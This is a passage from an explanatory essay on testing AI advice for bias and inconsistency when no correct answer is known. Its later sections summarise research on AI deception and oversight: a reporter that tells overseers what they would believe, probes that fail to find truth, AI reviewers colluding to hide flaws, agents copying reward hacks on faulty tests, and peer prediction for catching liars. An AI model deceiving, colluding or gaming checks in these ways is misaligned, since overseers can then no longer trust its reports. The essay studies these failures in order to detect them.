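A model that gives the same answer for every company may still have considered each one, because even a slight preference can produce identical recommendations. Suppose the descriptions are so brief that distinctiveness has a 60% chance of being the better option in every case. An adviser who has to choose should pick distinctiveness every time and would be right 60% of the time. An adviser who picked it at random in 60% of cases would be right only 52% of the time. Asking for a probability instead of a choice would help to show whether the model considered the company, because if it did, its probabilities should differ when the details do.

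Extreme cases can partly make up for the lack of known correct answers. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the overall pattern, because few people would advise a company about to run out of cash to focus on the long term.

Even without knowing the error rate, the owners can treat a fashionable recommendation as weak evidence about their own company and give more attention to advice that differs from what a model usually recommends. Say a model recommends distinctiveness to 95% of the companies that should choose it and to 90% of those that should compete on price. If the owners began undecided, that recommendation would raise their confidence in distinctiveness from 50% to only 51%. A recommendation to compete on price would raise their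 confidence in low prices to 67%, because the model gives that advice to 10% of the companies that should follow it and 5% of those that should not.

A small replication found that context mattered more. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the tensions. Specific details about an organisation changed both models' recommendations, and GPT-4o's reversed completely. The two studies' results may differ because the label "start-up" gives a model much less information than a description of the company's actual situation.

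The replication also tested a common remedy, telling the model to argue for the unfashionable option. Claude failed to comply in 75.0% of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5%. When told to argue for aggressive competition, Claude still wrote in terms of collaboration. If a model doesn't make a proper case for low prices, the owners need to get that case from another model or a person.

The owners also need to watch for advice to do everything. When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended both options, such as distinctive products and the lowest costs, which strategists consider a risky combination. Open questions make two wrong models less likely to give the same answer, but they also allow answers that recommend both options. The owners could instead ask how to divide $200,000 between new designs and cheaper production. If they force a choice between two options, they should swap the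 order as before, since Columbia Business School reports that models tend to favour the first one listed.

### A bias that eleven models shared

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, favour AI itself. The study had official records to compare the models' answers with.

In the first experiment, which resembled the strategy study, the models listed five options in answer to each of 100 questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear.

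Salary estimates can be checked against recorded salaries. The researchers took 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor records, half of them related to AI, and matched the two halves by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.03% and the others by 3.51%, a gap of 7.52 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.59 to 18.92 points.

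The researchers also had the models estimate how many degrees and other qualifications various programmes awarded, to rule out a general bias towards high technology. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28.47% more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing. Again, the difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

Someone who doubted one model's estimate of an AI salary and asked a second model would probably have received another overestimate, and asking the first model again wouldn't have helped either. The researchers exposed the bias by swapping the AI-related title and the ordinary one in 495 pairs of jobs while keeping everything else the same, including the occupation, location and industry. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17%.

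Part of that rise was justified, because the AI jobs in those pairs really did pay 2.66% more. The excess is

$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} - 1 \approx 7.3\%$$

Without the 2.66% figure, the swap would have shown that the models relied on the title, but not that they relied on it too much.

The furniture maker can run a cleaner version, because the names of its strategies add no information once the question describes them. The owners describe one plan as twelve door designs made to order at a 15% higher price, and the other as four standard doors at a 10% lower price. They ask the AI once with only these descriptions and once with the labels "differentiation" and "commoditization" added. If the recommendation changes, the labels caused it, since the kitchens and prices are the same.

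The owners can test for a bias this way only if they already suspect it. A question with 20 details allows 20 single changes and 190 combinations of two, and the owners won't try them all. Open-ended questions can suggest where to look. In Trabelsi and colleagues' lists, AI kept turning up in answers about unrelated decisions, which suggested a bias toward it. The owners could ask for advice on behalf of ten invented companies, note which recommendations recur, and test those. They should also vary the phrasing, because words such as "top" and "right now" made models recommend AI more often in other work the researchers mention.

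Changing a detail also can't reveal an error that affects both versions equally. The models overestimated ordinary salaries by 3.51%, and changing the title would not have revealed this. Similarly, a model that is too optimistic about every business could pass all of the owners' swaps.

### Moral and political advice that changes with the wording

No record can settle whether a family firm should close its factory if that would raise profits, but the owners can still check whether a model's answer depends on something irrelevant.

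*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether the writer, the other person, both or neither was at fault. The researchers then changed how they told the story or how they asked for the verdict.

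| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so that the model gives ordinary advice | 55.0% |

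For comparison, the models gave differing verdicts across three identical runs on 8.3% of the conflicts. Small edits therefore changed verdicts no more than ordinary randomness did, but changing the point of view or the format had a larger effect. GPT-4.1 seemed the most consistent, giving the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of conflicts, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions to the system message.

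In one conflict, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him.

The models were also much kinder to the writer when giving ordinary advice. They put the fault on the writer alone in 38.2% of unaltered conflicts when instructed to give a verdict, but in 9.2% without that instruction, partly because 21% of the replies then contained no clear verdict. Someone who simply tells a chatbot about a quarrel will usually get the kinder response. The owners could ask for a verdict and for open advice in separate sessions, and treat a difference between the answers as a sign that the model's judgment is not stable.

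These models are no longer current, but the four that could reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social pressure in the prompt is enough to shift a model's moral judgements, including in harmful directions. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model's moral position can depend on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively, even when the model passes tests with paraphrases and new formatting. The owners can check this by asking "Should we close the factory?" and "Should we keep the factory open?" in separate sessions. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer came from the phrasing.

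Political positions are steadier in some respects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and in 118 of the 216 cases the model kept the same position under different prompts. Mistral's model changed its position on 19 of the 24 issues. Some positions reversed when the question was asked in a different language, perhaps because Turkish texts more often support Turkey's side in a dispute with Greece, and Greek texts more often support Greece's. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) deals with this instability by measuring each position in seven ways, of which five use direct questions and two use open-ended replies.

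*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the voting instructions sometimes made smaller models switch between voting for and against a motion, but the models' general political leanings stayed the same. Averaging a model's answers over many wordings will therefore remove the random switches but not the leaning.

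Framing checks are harder to apply to value questions because people may disagree about which details are irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features of a situation that change people's moral judgements, including how close they are to those affected. If a model is less likely to recommend closing the factory when the workers are the owners' neighbours, some owners will call that bias and others loyalty. The owners have to decide whether that closeness should matter before they can interpret the result.

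### Whether a model's values hold together

A consistency check on values can use trade-offs. If a model ranks saving 40 jobs above raising profits by a tenth, it should also rank saving 60 jobs above the same rise in profits. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular: saving 60 jobs is better than saving 40, saving 40 is better than the rise in profits, and the rise in profits is better than saving 60.

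Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran this test on a large scale. They wrote 146 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. They had another model check the order and kept the 100 ladders that passed. Each tested model then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A better version should win against any one of those outcomes at least as often as a worse version does. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but the whole ladder fails if the fifth version wins only 48% of the time.

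On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The standard is strict, since one slight dip in a win rate counts as a failure, and most win rates rose overall. But confusion about which version was better can't explain the failures, because the models picked the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

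Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the tests, fewer than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini at 54.1%. Letting the models reason first raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6% and Mini's to 74.3%, although one model from another developer did worse with reasoning. The models were least coherent about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training texts contain conflicting views on those subjects. If so, the check is most likely to fail on the contested questions for which people might want advice.

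Other researchers find models' preferences more consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) summarises work by Mazeika and colleagues, who collected 23 models' choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single preference scale to each model. The scales fitted larger models' choices better, even when the questions were in another language. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, but adds that the prompt and the model's reasoning affect how the model expresses those values. These findings are partly compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' results, because a scale can describe most of a model's choices well and still fail to predict what the model does when one option improves a little.

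Even if a future model passes every ladder, that shows only that it has a stable position. A model that always puts profit first and one that always puts jobs first would both pass, yet they would give the owners opposite advice. A stable position is still useful because the owners can allow for a known leaning, as they would with an accountant who always recommends caution. They should work out the leaning from the model's choices in particular cases. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values differed from those their decisions implied.

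Agreement between models is also a poor guide to the right values. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models grew larger, those from different developers came to have more similar preferences. If informed people are evenly divided on a question and every model takes the same side, it is more likely that the models were trained similarly than that they found a moral insight half of those people missed.

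The owners can avoid asking for a moral verdict by turning the value question into a price. Suppose the models estimate that distinctive kitchens would earn $300,000 a year and keep 40 jobs, while cheap kitchens with imported parts would earn $420,000 and keep 15. Cheap kitchens would bring in $120,000 more and cost 25 jobs, so keeping each job costs

$$\frac{120{,}000}{25} = \$4{,}800 \text{ a year}$$

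Owners should prefer distinctive kitchens if they would pay more than that to save a job, and cheap ones if they would pay less. Only the estimates come from the models, and the owners can test them like any others. If the real difference in earnings is $200,000, the price rises to $8,000 per job, and some owners may change their minds.

### Using disagreement to find the options

When no answer key exists, disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. Rogelberg reports that the strategy researchers themselves suggest using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots. The owners would consult several models to learn which positions a reasonable adviser might take and the arguments for each, and then make the choice themselves.

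Disagreement between models can also show which questions are open. On average, two of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of the conflicts. In a separate test of reasoning models, agreement was 81.7% on conflicts where the models rarely reconsidered their conclusions and 24.6% on those where they often did, which were probably the ambiguous ones. When Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave models a manager's flawed instructions, some models challenged the instructions and others complied, so a manager who consulted several would have had some warning.

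More options don't guarantee a better choice. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a trial with 305 MBA students in which help from a language model increased the number of alternatives they produced. The title suggests that it also reduced their strategic focus.

A more serious objection is that the models may cover only a small part of the range. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. Asked which book would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they said computer science 90% of the time. When they named a place to invest $10,000, it was an index fund 98% of the time. When told to avoid the obvious answer, nearly all of them gave the same second answer.

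The index fund may well be good advice for most people, since many financial experts would say the same. There is no comparable reason for almost everyone to need the same book. A reader can't distinguish these cases by the level of agreement alone.

A narrow range of strategies can also look complete. Suppose two models each list ten strategies for the furniture maker, and eight appear on both lists. If the lists were independent samples of all the reasonable strategies, a standard estimate of the total would be $10 \times 10 / 8 = 12.5$. Together the lists contain 12 different strategies, so the owners would seem to have found nearly all of them. But if the models favour the same ideas, the lists could overlap this much even if both miss many other strategies.

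Shared advice can also make competing businesses more alike. If every kitchen maker in a region asks a chatbot and hears that it should be distinctive, they may all bring out similar kitchens, and a company that competes on price could have that part of the market to itself. Neely suggests that boards ask which parts of an AI-assisted strategy paper a competitor couldn't have generated the same morning.

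In Collier's experiment, the answers did change when the question included specific details that other people wouldn't supply. The furniture maker has plenty of these, such as the reasons customers gave for cancelling orders. Before showing the models' lists to the workshop foreman and a few former customers, the owners can also ask them what the company should do. If a suggestion is on none of the lists, it is worth asking the models for the strongest case in its favour.

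## Advisers that try to pass the checks

The furniture maker's owners assume that the adviser's errors are accidents when they swap the names of their strategies or put one question to ten fresh copies of a model. An accidental error, such as one learned from a false figure in the training text, doesn't change to suit the test. But an adviser could also choose the answers most likely to pass. It might have a hidden aim, or its developer might have rewarded answers that seemed convincing and consistent, much as a developer could optimise forecasters for a consistency score. In both cases, wrong advice passes more often, so a pass is weaker evidence that the advice is right.

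### An adviser that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people pick a series whose predicted footage looks good. Some series would leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the lens. The prediction model must represent this tampering in some form, because it predicts the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't reveal it. The designers therefore add a second part, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

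People can train the reporter only on situations in which they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well there. One, the direct translator, puts what the prediction model has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers while the camera works. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Any mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator, because it copies them.

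The human simulator's answers are consistent because they all come from a person's picture of the vault, which is itself consistent. A person who thinks the diamond is on its pedestal will also think that nobody has carried it off and that the thief has failed. The simulator will therefore give the same answer when a question is reworded, and its answers to follow-up questions will fit its earlier ones.

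An adviser of this kind would tell the furniture maker's owners what they would conclude for themselves. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which a questioner asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model says yes, because that is the answer the questioner is most likely to believe, and then blames all the world's problems on the questioner's outgroup.

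Christiano and colleagues considered catching the simulator by comparing its answers across situations. If two cases are almost identical, except that people could see the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably basing its answers on what people can see. The owners could try this with a timber contract that raises prices by 20% after the first year. In one session, they would give the adviser a version with the increase written in plain words. In another, the increase would appear only through a cross-reference to a price schedule, which a hurried reader would miss. If the adviser allows for the increase only in the first session, it may be telling the owners what they would have noticed, although it may also have missed the cross-reference itself.

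A reporter could learn to pass these comparisons too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent story nearly always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. They also worry that, for a sufficiently complicated AI, the false story could be easier to learn than honest translation. Translating honestly gets harder as the AI's picture of the world becomes more complicated, whereas the difficulty of looking consistent depends mostly on the checks that people can apply. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and say that some check might make honesty much easier than faking.

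Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related failure. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same reassuring answer whether or not the diamond is safe. But a reporter could earn that reward by randomly picking one of the possible worlds that fit the footage and describing it. Its answers would vary and agree with everything people could see, without giving any information about the diamond.

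### Looking for consistency inside the model

If an adviser can tailor its words, researchers might do better to examine the internal activity that produces them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which applies a consistency check to that activity. For each question, the researchers write one text that answers yes, $x^+$, and one that answers no, $x^-$. They feed both to the model, record its activity, and train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activity into a probability that the text is true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training instead penalises it by

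$$\left[p(x^+) - \big(1 - p(x^-)\big)\right]^2$$

If the probe gives yes 90% and no 10%, the penalty is zero. If it gives them 90% and 40%, the penalty is $(0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 0.09$. A second penalty discourages probabilities near 50%, because a probe that gave every answer 50% would also be consistent. Burns and colleagues expected this search to find the truth because few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy the same conditions.

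Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the consistency checks by tracking an arbitrary feature. For example, a probe could give yes 100% and no 0% whenever the question mentions a price, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 100% and the probe never hedges, so it incurs no penalty, although it has learned nothing about which answers are true.

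The proof does not show which feature the search will find in a real model. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the search tended to find the most prominent feature in the model's activity, which in several settings was not knowledge. They expect later methods that work without known answers to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The human simulator poses the same difficulty, because a person who believes that the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it is gone. A probe that found the person's beliefs would therefore pass the consistency test as easily as one that found the truth.

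Later lie detectors, such as the classifier in *Did you lie?*, avoid this ambiguity by learning from statements that researchers know to be lies. That works only if lies about uncheckable matters look the same inside the model as lies about checkable ones.

### Whether separate advisers would cover for each other

A second model could expose a misleading adviser if the two don't collude. Eric Drexler, who also proposed the competing planning teams, argued in 2022 that AI safety researchers had wrongly taken collusion among advanced systems for granted. He restated the case in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The table's last column applies these conditions to two chatbots that the owners consult.

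| Easier if the systems | Harder if the systems | Two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Are few | Are many | Easier |
| Can succeed although some refuse | Fail if any one refuses | Harder: one objection can expose the flaw |
| Have similar histories and goals | Have different or opposed ones | Easier, if their training overlaps |
| Communicate freely | Communicate through narrow channels | Harder, if the owners pass nothing between them |
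| Decide repeatedly and watch each other | Decide once and see little | Harder, in fresh sessions |
| All know these circumstances | Lack that knowledge | Depends partly on what the question gives away |

Drexler points out that good engineering creates most of the conditions that make collusion harder anyway. People who want reliable answers already have reasons to have several different systems make proposals and others criticise them. But when a commenter objected in 2022 that copies of one model would have no reason to betray each other, Drexler agreed that a system may have to treat several copies as a single source.

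Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, replied to the 2022 version that such arrangements would fail against systems much smarter than their designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, Yudkowsky expected them to find a way. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Yudkowsky made a partial exception for two systems with exactly opposite goals, and accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to make the world safe from stronger ones.

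A simple calculation shows where the two positions part. Suppose a reviewer notices a flaw that it would prefer to keep hidden. It gains 1 by reporting the flaw, or 10 if the flaw stays hidden, which happens only if every other reviewer also keeps quiet. If it expects each of the others to keep quiet with probability $q$, independently, then with $k$ reviewers in all it does better to report when

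$$1 > 10\,q^{\,k-1}$$

With two reviewers and $q = 0.6$, silence is worth 6, so the reviewer says nothing. With ten, silence is worth $10 \times 0.6^9 \approx 0.1$, so the reviewer reports. This is why Drexler favors large groups. Yudkowsky replies that the reviewers may be able to predict one another very well. If that raises $q$ to 0.99, silence is still worth 9.1 with ten reviewers. Drexler proposes keeping $q$ low by making the reviewers different and restricting what each knows about the others.

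Drexler argued that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one example that fails doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky did not prove that every arrangement fails, and said such a proof was unlikely to appear. The owners have only two chatbots, the fewest that can check each other, so they need to compensate in other ways. They also can't tell collusion from shared ignorance by the results, because neither model reports the flaw whether both missed it or both agreed to hide it.

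### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Bad behaviour can pass between AI systems without any plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

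When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' work, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Once it contained a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% of those that saw it cheated too.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but that any cheat, even a rejected one, also shows agents a method that works. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. A single warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

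The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

All of this evidence concerns cheating on programming tasks, not advice, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. An adviser has no faulty test to get past. But if something similar happens with advice, a second model that reads the first one's report could copy its bad behaviour, for instance by inventing a market figure after seeing that the owners had accepted an invented one. Having the second model answer without seeing the report avoids this.

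Fresh sessions also seem to help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

### Scoring advisers by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction is designed to make honesty the adviser's best strategy, whereas the checks so far look for signs of bad advice. Researchers developed it to get honest answers from crowds of people when nobody had an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

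The method scores an adviser by how much its answer helps to predict the other advisers' answers. A third model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, makes the predictions. It may know far less than the advisers. The procedure for two advisers, A and B, is as follows:

1. The expert reads a few earlier questions with both advisers' answers, to learn how the two sets of answers relate.
2. It reads the new question and A's answer, and the program records the probability that the expert gives to B's actual answer.
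3. The program repeats this without showing the expert any of A's answers.
4. A's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

With more advisers and experts, the program adds up the results. If $A_s$ is the answer of the adviser being scored, $A_t$ is another adviser's answer and $P_j$ is the probability given by expert $j$, the score is

$$S_s = \sum_{t \ne s}\sum_{j} \Big[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\Big]$$

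Suppose the owners ask A and B whether customers care more about design or price at each of many kitchen companies. The right answer is design for half of the companies and price for the other half. Each adviser privately reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they reach the same conclusion $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Before seeing A's answer, the expert gives each of B's possible answers a probability of 50%. Afterwards, it gives 68% to the answer that matches A's. A then scores $\ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31$ if B's answer matches and $\ln(0.32/0.50) = -0.45$ if it doesn't.

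| What the advisers report | How often they match | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report their real conclusions | 68% | 0.07 |
| A reports the opposite, B is honest | 32% | −0.21 |
| A always says "design", B is honest | 50% | −0.07 |
| Both report the opposite | 68% | 0.07 |

If B is honest, A loses by lying or by always giving the fashionable answer. This works without anyone having to find out what any company's customers really want.

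The score rewards A for helping the expert predict B's answers, whether or not A and B agree. If B nearly always contradicts A, the expert can learn that pattern from earlier questions, and A's answers will still earn points. An adviser that understands a hard problem can also help the expert predict where a weaker adviser will go wrong. Simple voting would count the disagreement against A in both cases.

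### What the honesty theorem promises

The first theorem assumes that advisers and experts share the same prior, meaning the same starting beliefs about how likely each combination of private conclusions is. In the example, everyone would have to agree on the 50% and the 68%. Under this assumption, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, so no adviser can expect to gain by being the only one to change. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

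The proof has two steps. First, if A distorts its answers while everyone else stays honest, the expert's predictions of B become worse on average, so A's expected score can't rise. Second, Qiu and colleagues show that the honest score measures how much information A's private conclusion carries about B's, which is 0.07 in the example. Processing a message can't add information to it, which is a standard result in information theory. The advisers' reports therefore can't give the expert more information about one another than their conclusions would have, whatever rule the advisers use to turn conclusions into reports.

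Reversing every answer, however, loses no information, so the table's bottom row scores exactly as well as the top one. Reversal is also an equilibrium, because the score of an adviser that switched to honesty on its own would fall to −0.21. The theorem guarantees that honesty is among the best equilibria, but not that it is the only one or that the advisers will reach it. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover an adviser that deceives alone, but not collusion.

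Real models don't share a prior, since they learned from different data. A second theorem replaces this assumption with a large and varied pool. It treats each adviser's and expert's prior as a random draw from one population, and limits how far those priors can differ. If there are $n$ advisers and $m$ experts, honesty is then within $\epsilon$ of every adviser's best strategy, with probability $1-\delta$, as long as

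$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and $L_0$ limits how much the priors disagree. Intuitively, a lie tailored to particular listeners no longer benefits the liar when the listeners are many and varied.

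For the kitchen question, $I_0$ is about 0.45, and $L_0$ is about 0.41 if no two priors differ by more than a factor of 1.5 on any answer. Even here, the formula requires about 1,100 advisers and as many experts for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 95% probability. A smaller pool may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A possible gain of 0.05 from lying is also not much less than the honest score of 0.07.

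### Small experts and much larger advisers

The experiments were more encouraging than that calculation. Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects, and used the known answers only to check the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model that supplied the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

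Another test was whether the scores could tell honest copies of a model from copies instructed to give false but convincing answers. The largest advisers had 27 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest expert. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the gap in size widened. Judges that marked the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

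Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone hardly needs a witness, so a false witness does little damage. But a juror who can't has to rely on the witness, so a lie makes their prediction much worse and the liar loses more points.

The method made many mistakes on single questions. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B higher than the lying copy on 79% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The expert's size did not fully explain its accuracy, since one with 3 billion parameters reached only 44% on the same model.

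Deceptive advisers also did better when there were more of them. In groups of four copies of Llama, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive copies higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the results became mixed only when three of the four were lying. A pair with one liar is also half deceptive, but Qiu and colleagues report that pairs often worked.

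Most of these models lied because they were instructed to. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human approval. Small experts could identify its answers too, but it hadn't learned to beat peer prediction specifically.

### When a shared mistake earns a high score

Honest advice can still be wrong, and peer prediction can reward the mistake. Suppose A and B both learned from the same articles that young companies should sell design and old ones should compete on price. They apply this rule sincerely to the kitchen companies, where age has nothing to do with what customers want. They are then right only half the time, but they give the same answer to 95% of the questions. Once the expert has learned this pattern, A's average score is

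$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.50} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} \approx 0.49$$

That is more than seven times what A earned when both advisers were right 80% of the time. Neither adviser is lying, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem is about reporting beliefs honestly, and a shared misconception is a belief that predicts other advisers' answers very well. Training on the score could strengthen such a misconception, because models that gave it up would lose points.

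Qiu and colleagues suspected that their method might only be rewarding similarity to an honest majority, so they repeated the test with advisers from different model families. The small experts still did well, which rules out the simplest version of the worry. The experiment didn't test what happens when all the families share a misconception, because the honest models were not all wrong in the same way.

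Their tests of correctness are more relevant to this problem, because an honest answer can still be wrong. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were right.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct marking |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
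| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations of this kind are low even for a useful score, because each answer is either right or wrong. The negative correlations are harder to explain this way, since they mean that with the two largest experts, right answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They think advisers' priors may differ less in the sciences. Advice about a furniture maker's strategy is probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

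The owners could run the method themselves, since it needs only the advisers' written answers and a small open model to act as the expert. Each question would take a few seconds on a professional graphics processor, judging by the running times that Qiu and colleagues report for somewhat larger experts. But the owners' scores would not make a commercial chatbot more honest, because its developer never trained it on them. Peer prediction would only give the owners one more indirect check. They should choose the expert as Qiu and colleagues recommend, by trying several models on questions with known answers. If none of the models gives higher scores to the advisers that answered correctly, the owners should drop the method.

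## Combining the results into a decision

After running the checks, the furniture maker's owners may have a recommendation that stayed the same when the question was reworded, a forecast that contradicted its own parts and a matching answer from a second model. These results overlap because one mistaken assumption can produce several of them. The owners therefore need a plan for combining them, preferably before they see the first answer.

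### The order of work

Before seeing any AI advice, each owner should read their own sales figures and write down which strategy they favour, how likely they think it is to succeed, and why. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people's ratings much more when people read the summary before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

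Next, the owners write down which results would count against the advice. If they choose the criterion after seeing the results, they can usually find one that their favourite strategy passes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 defensible ways to test whether an irrelevant number sways language models, and shows that different choices can lead to different conclusions.

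| Check, in order | Sessions | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 50 | Distinctiveness wins nine of ten neutral sessions, but three or fewer in some changed version |
| Related questions | 35 | Two routes to the same probability differ by more than ten points |
| Cross-examination | 15 | Most fresh copies contradict a premise that the recommendation needs |
| Blind second model | 10 | It recommends a different strategy in most sessions |

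The framing check takes the most sessions, but it comes first because it needs the least thought from the owners and a failure can make the later checks unnecessary. If the recommendation changes when the options swap places, there is little point in cross-examining it. The second model comes last because by then the owners know which premises matter and can ask it about those too, still without showing it the first model's answers.

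People can abandon a view even after writing it down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with AI help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The written record still lets the owners see afterwards what changed their minds.

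### A worked example

Suppose the recommendation has a 70% chance of being right, a 15% chance of being wrong in a way specific to this model, and a 15% chance of being wrong in a way that other models share. The numbers here are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments, in which shared errors pass most checks.

| | Right | Model-specific error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
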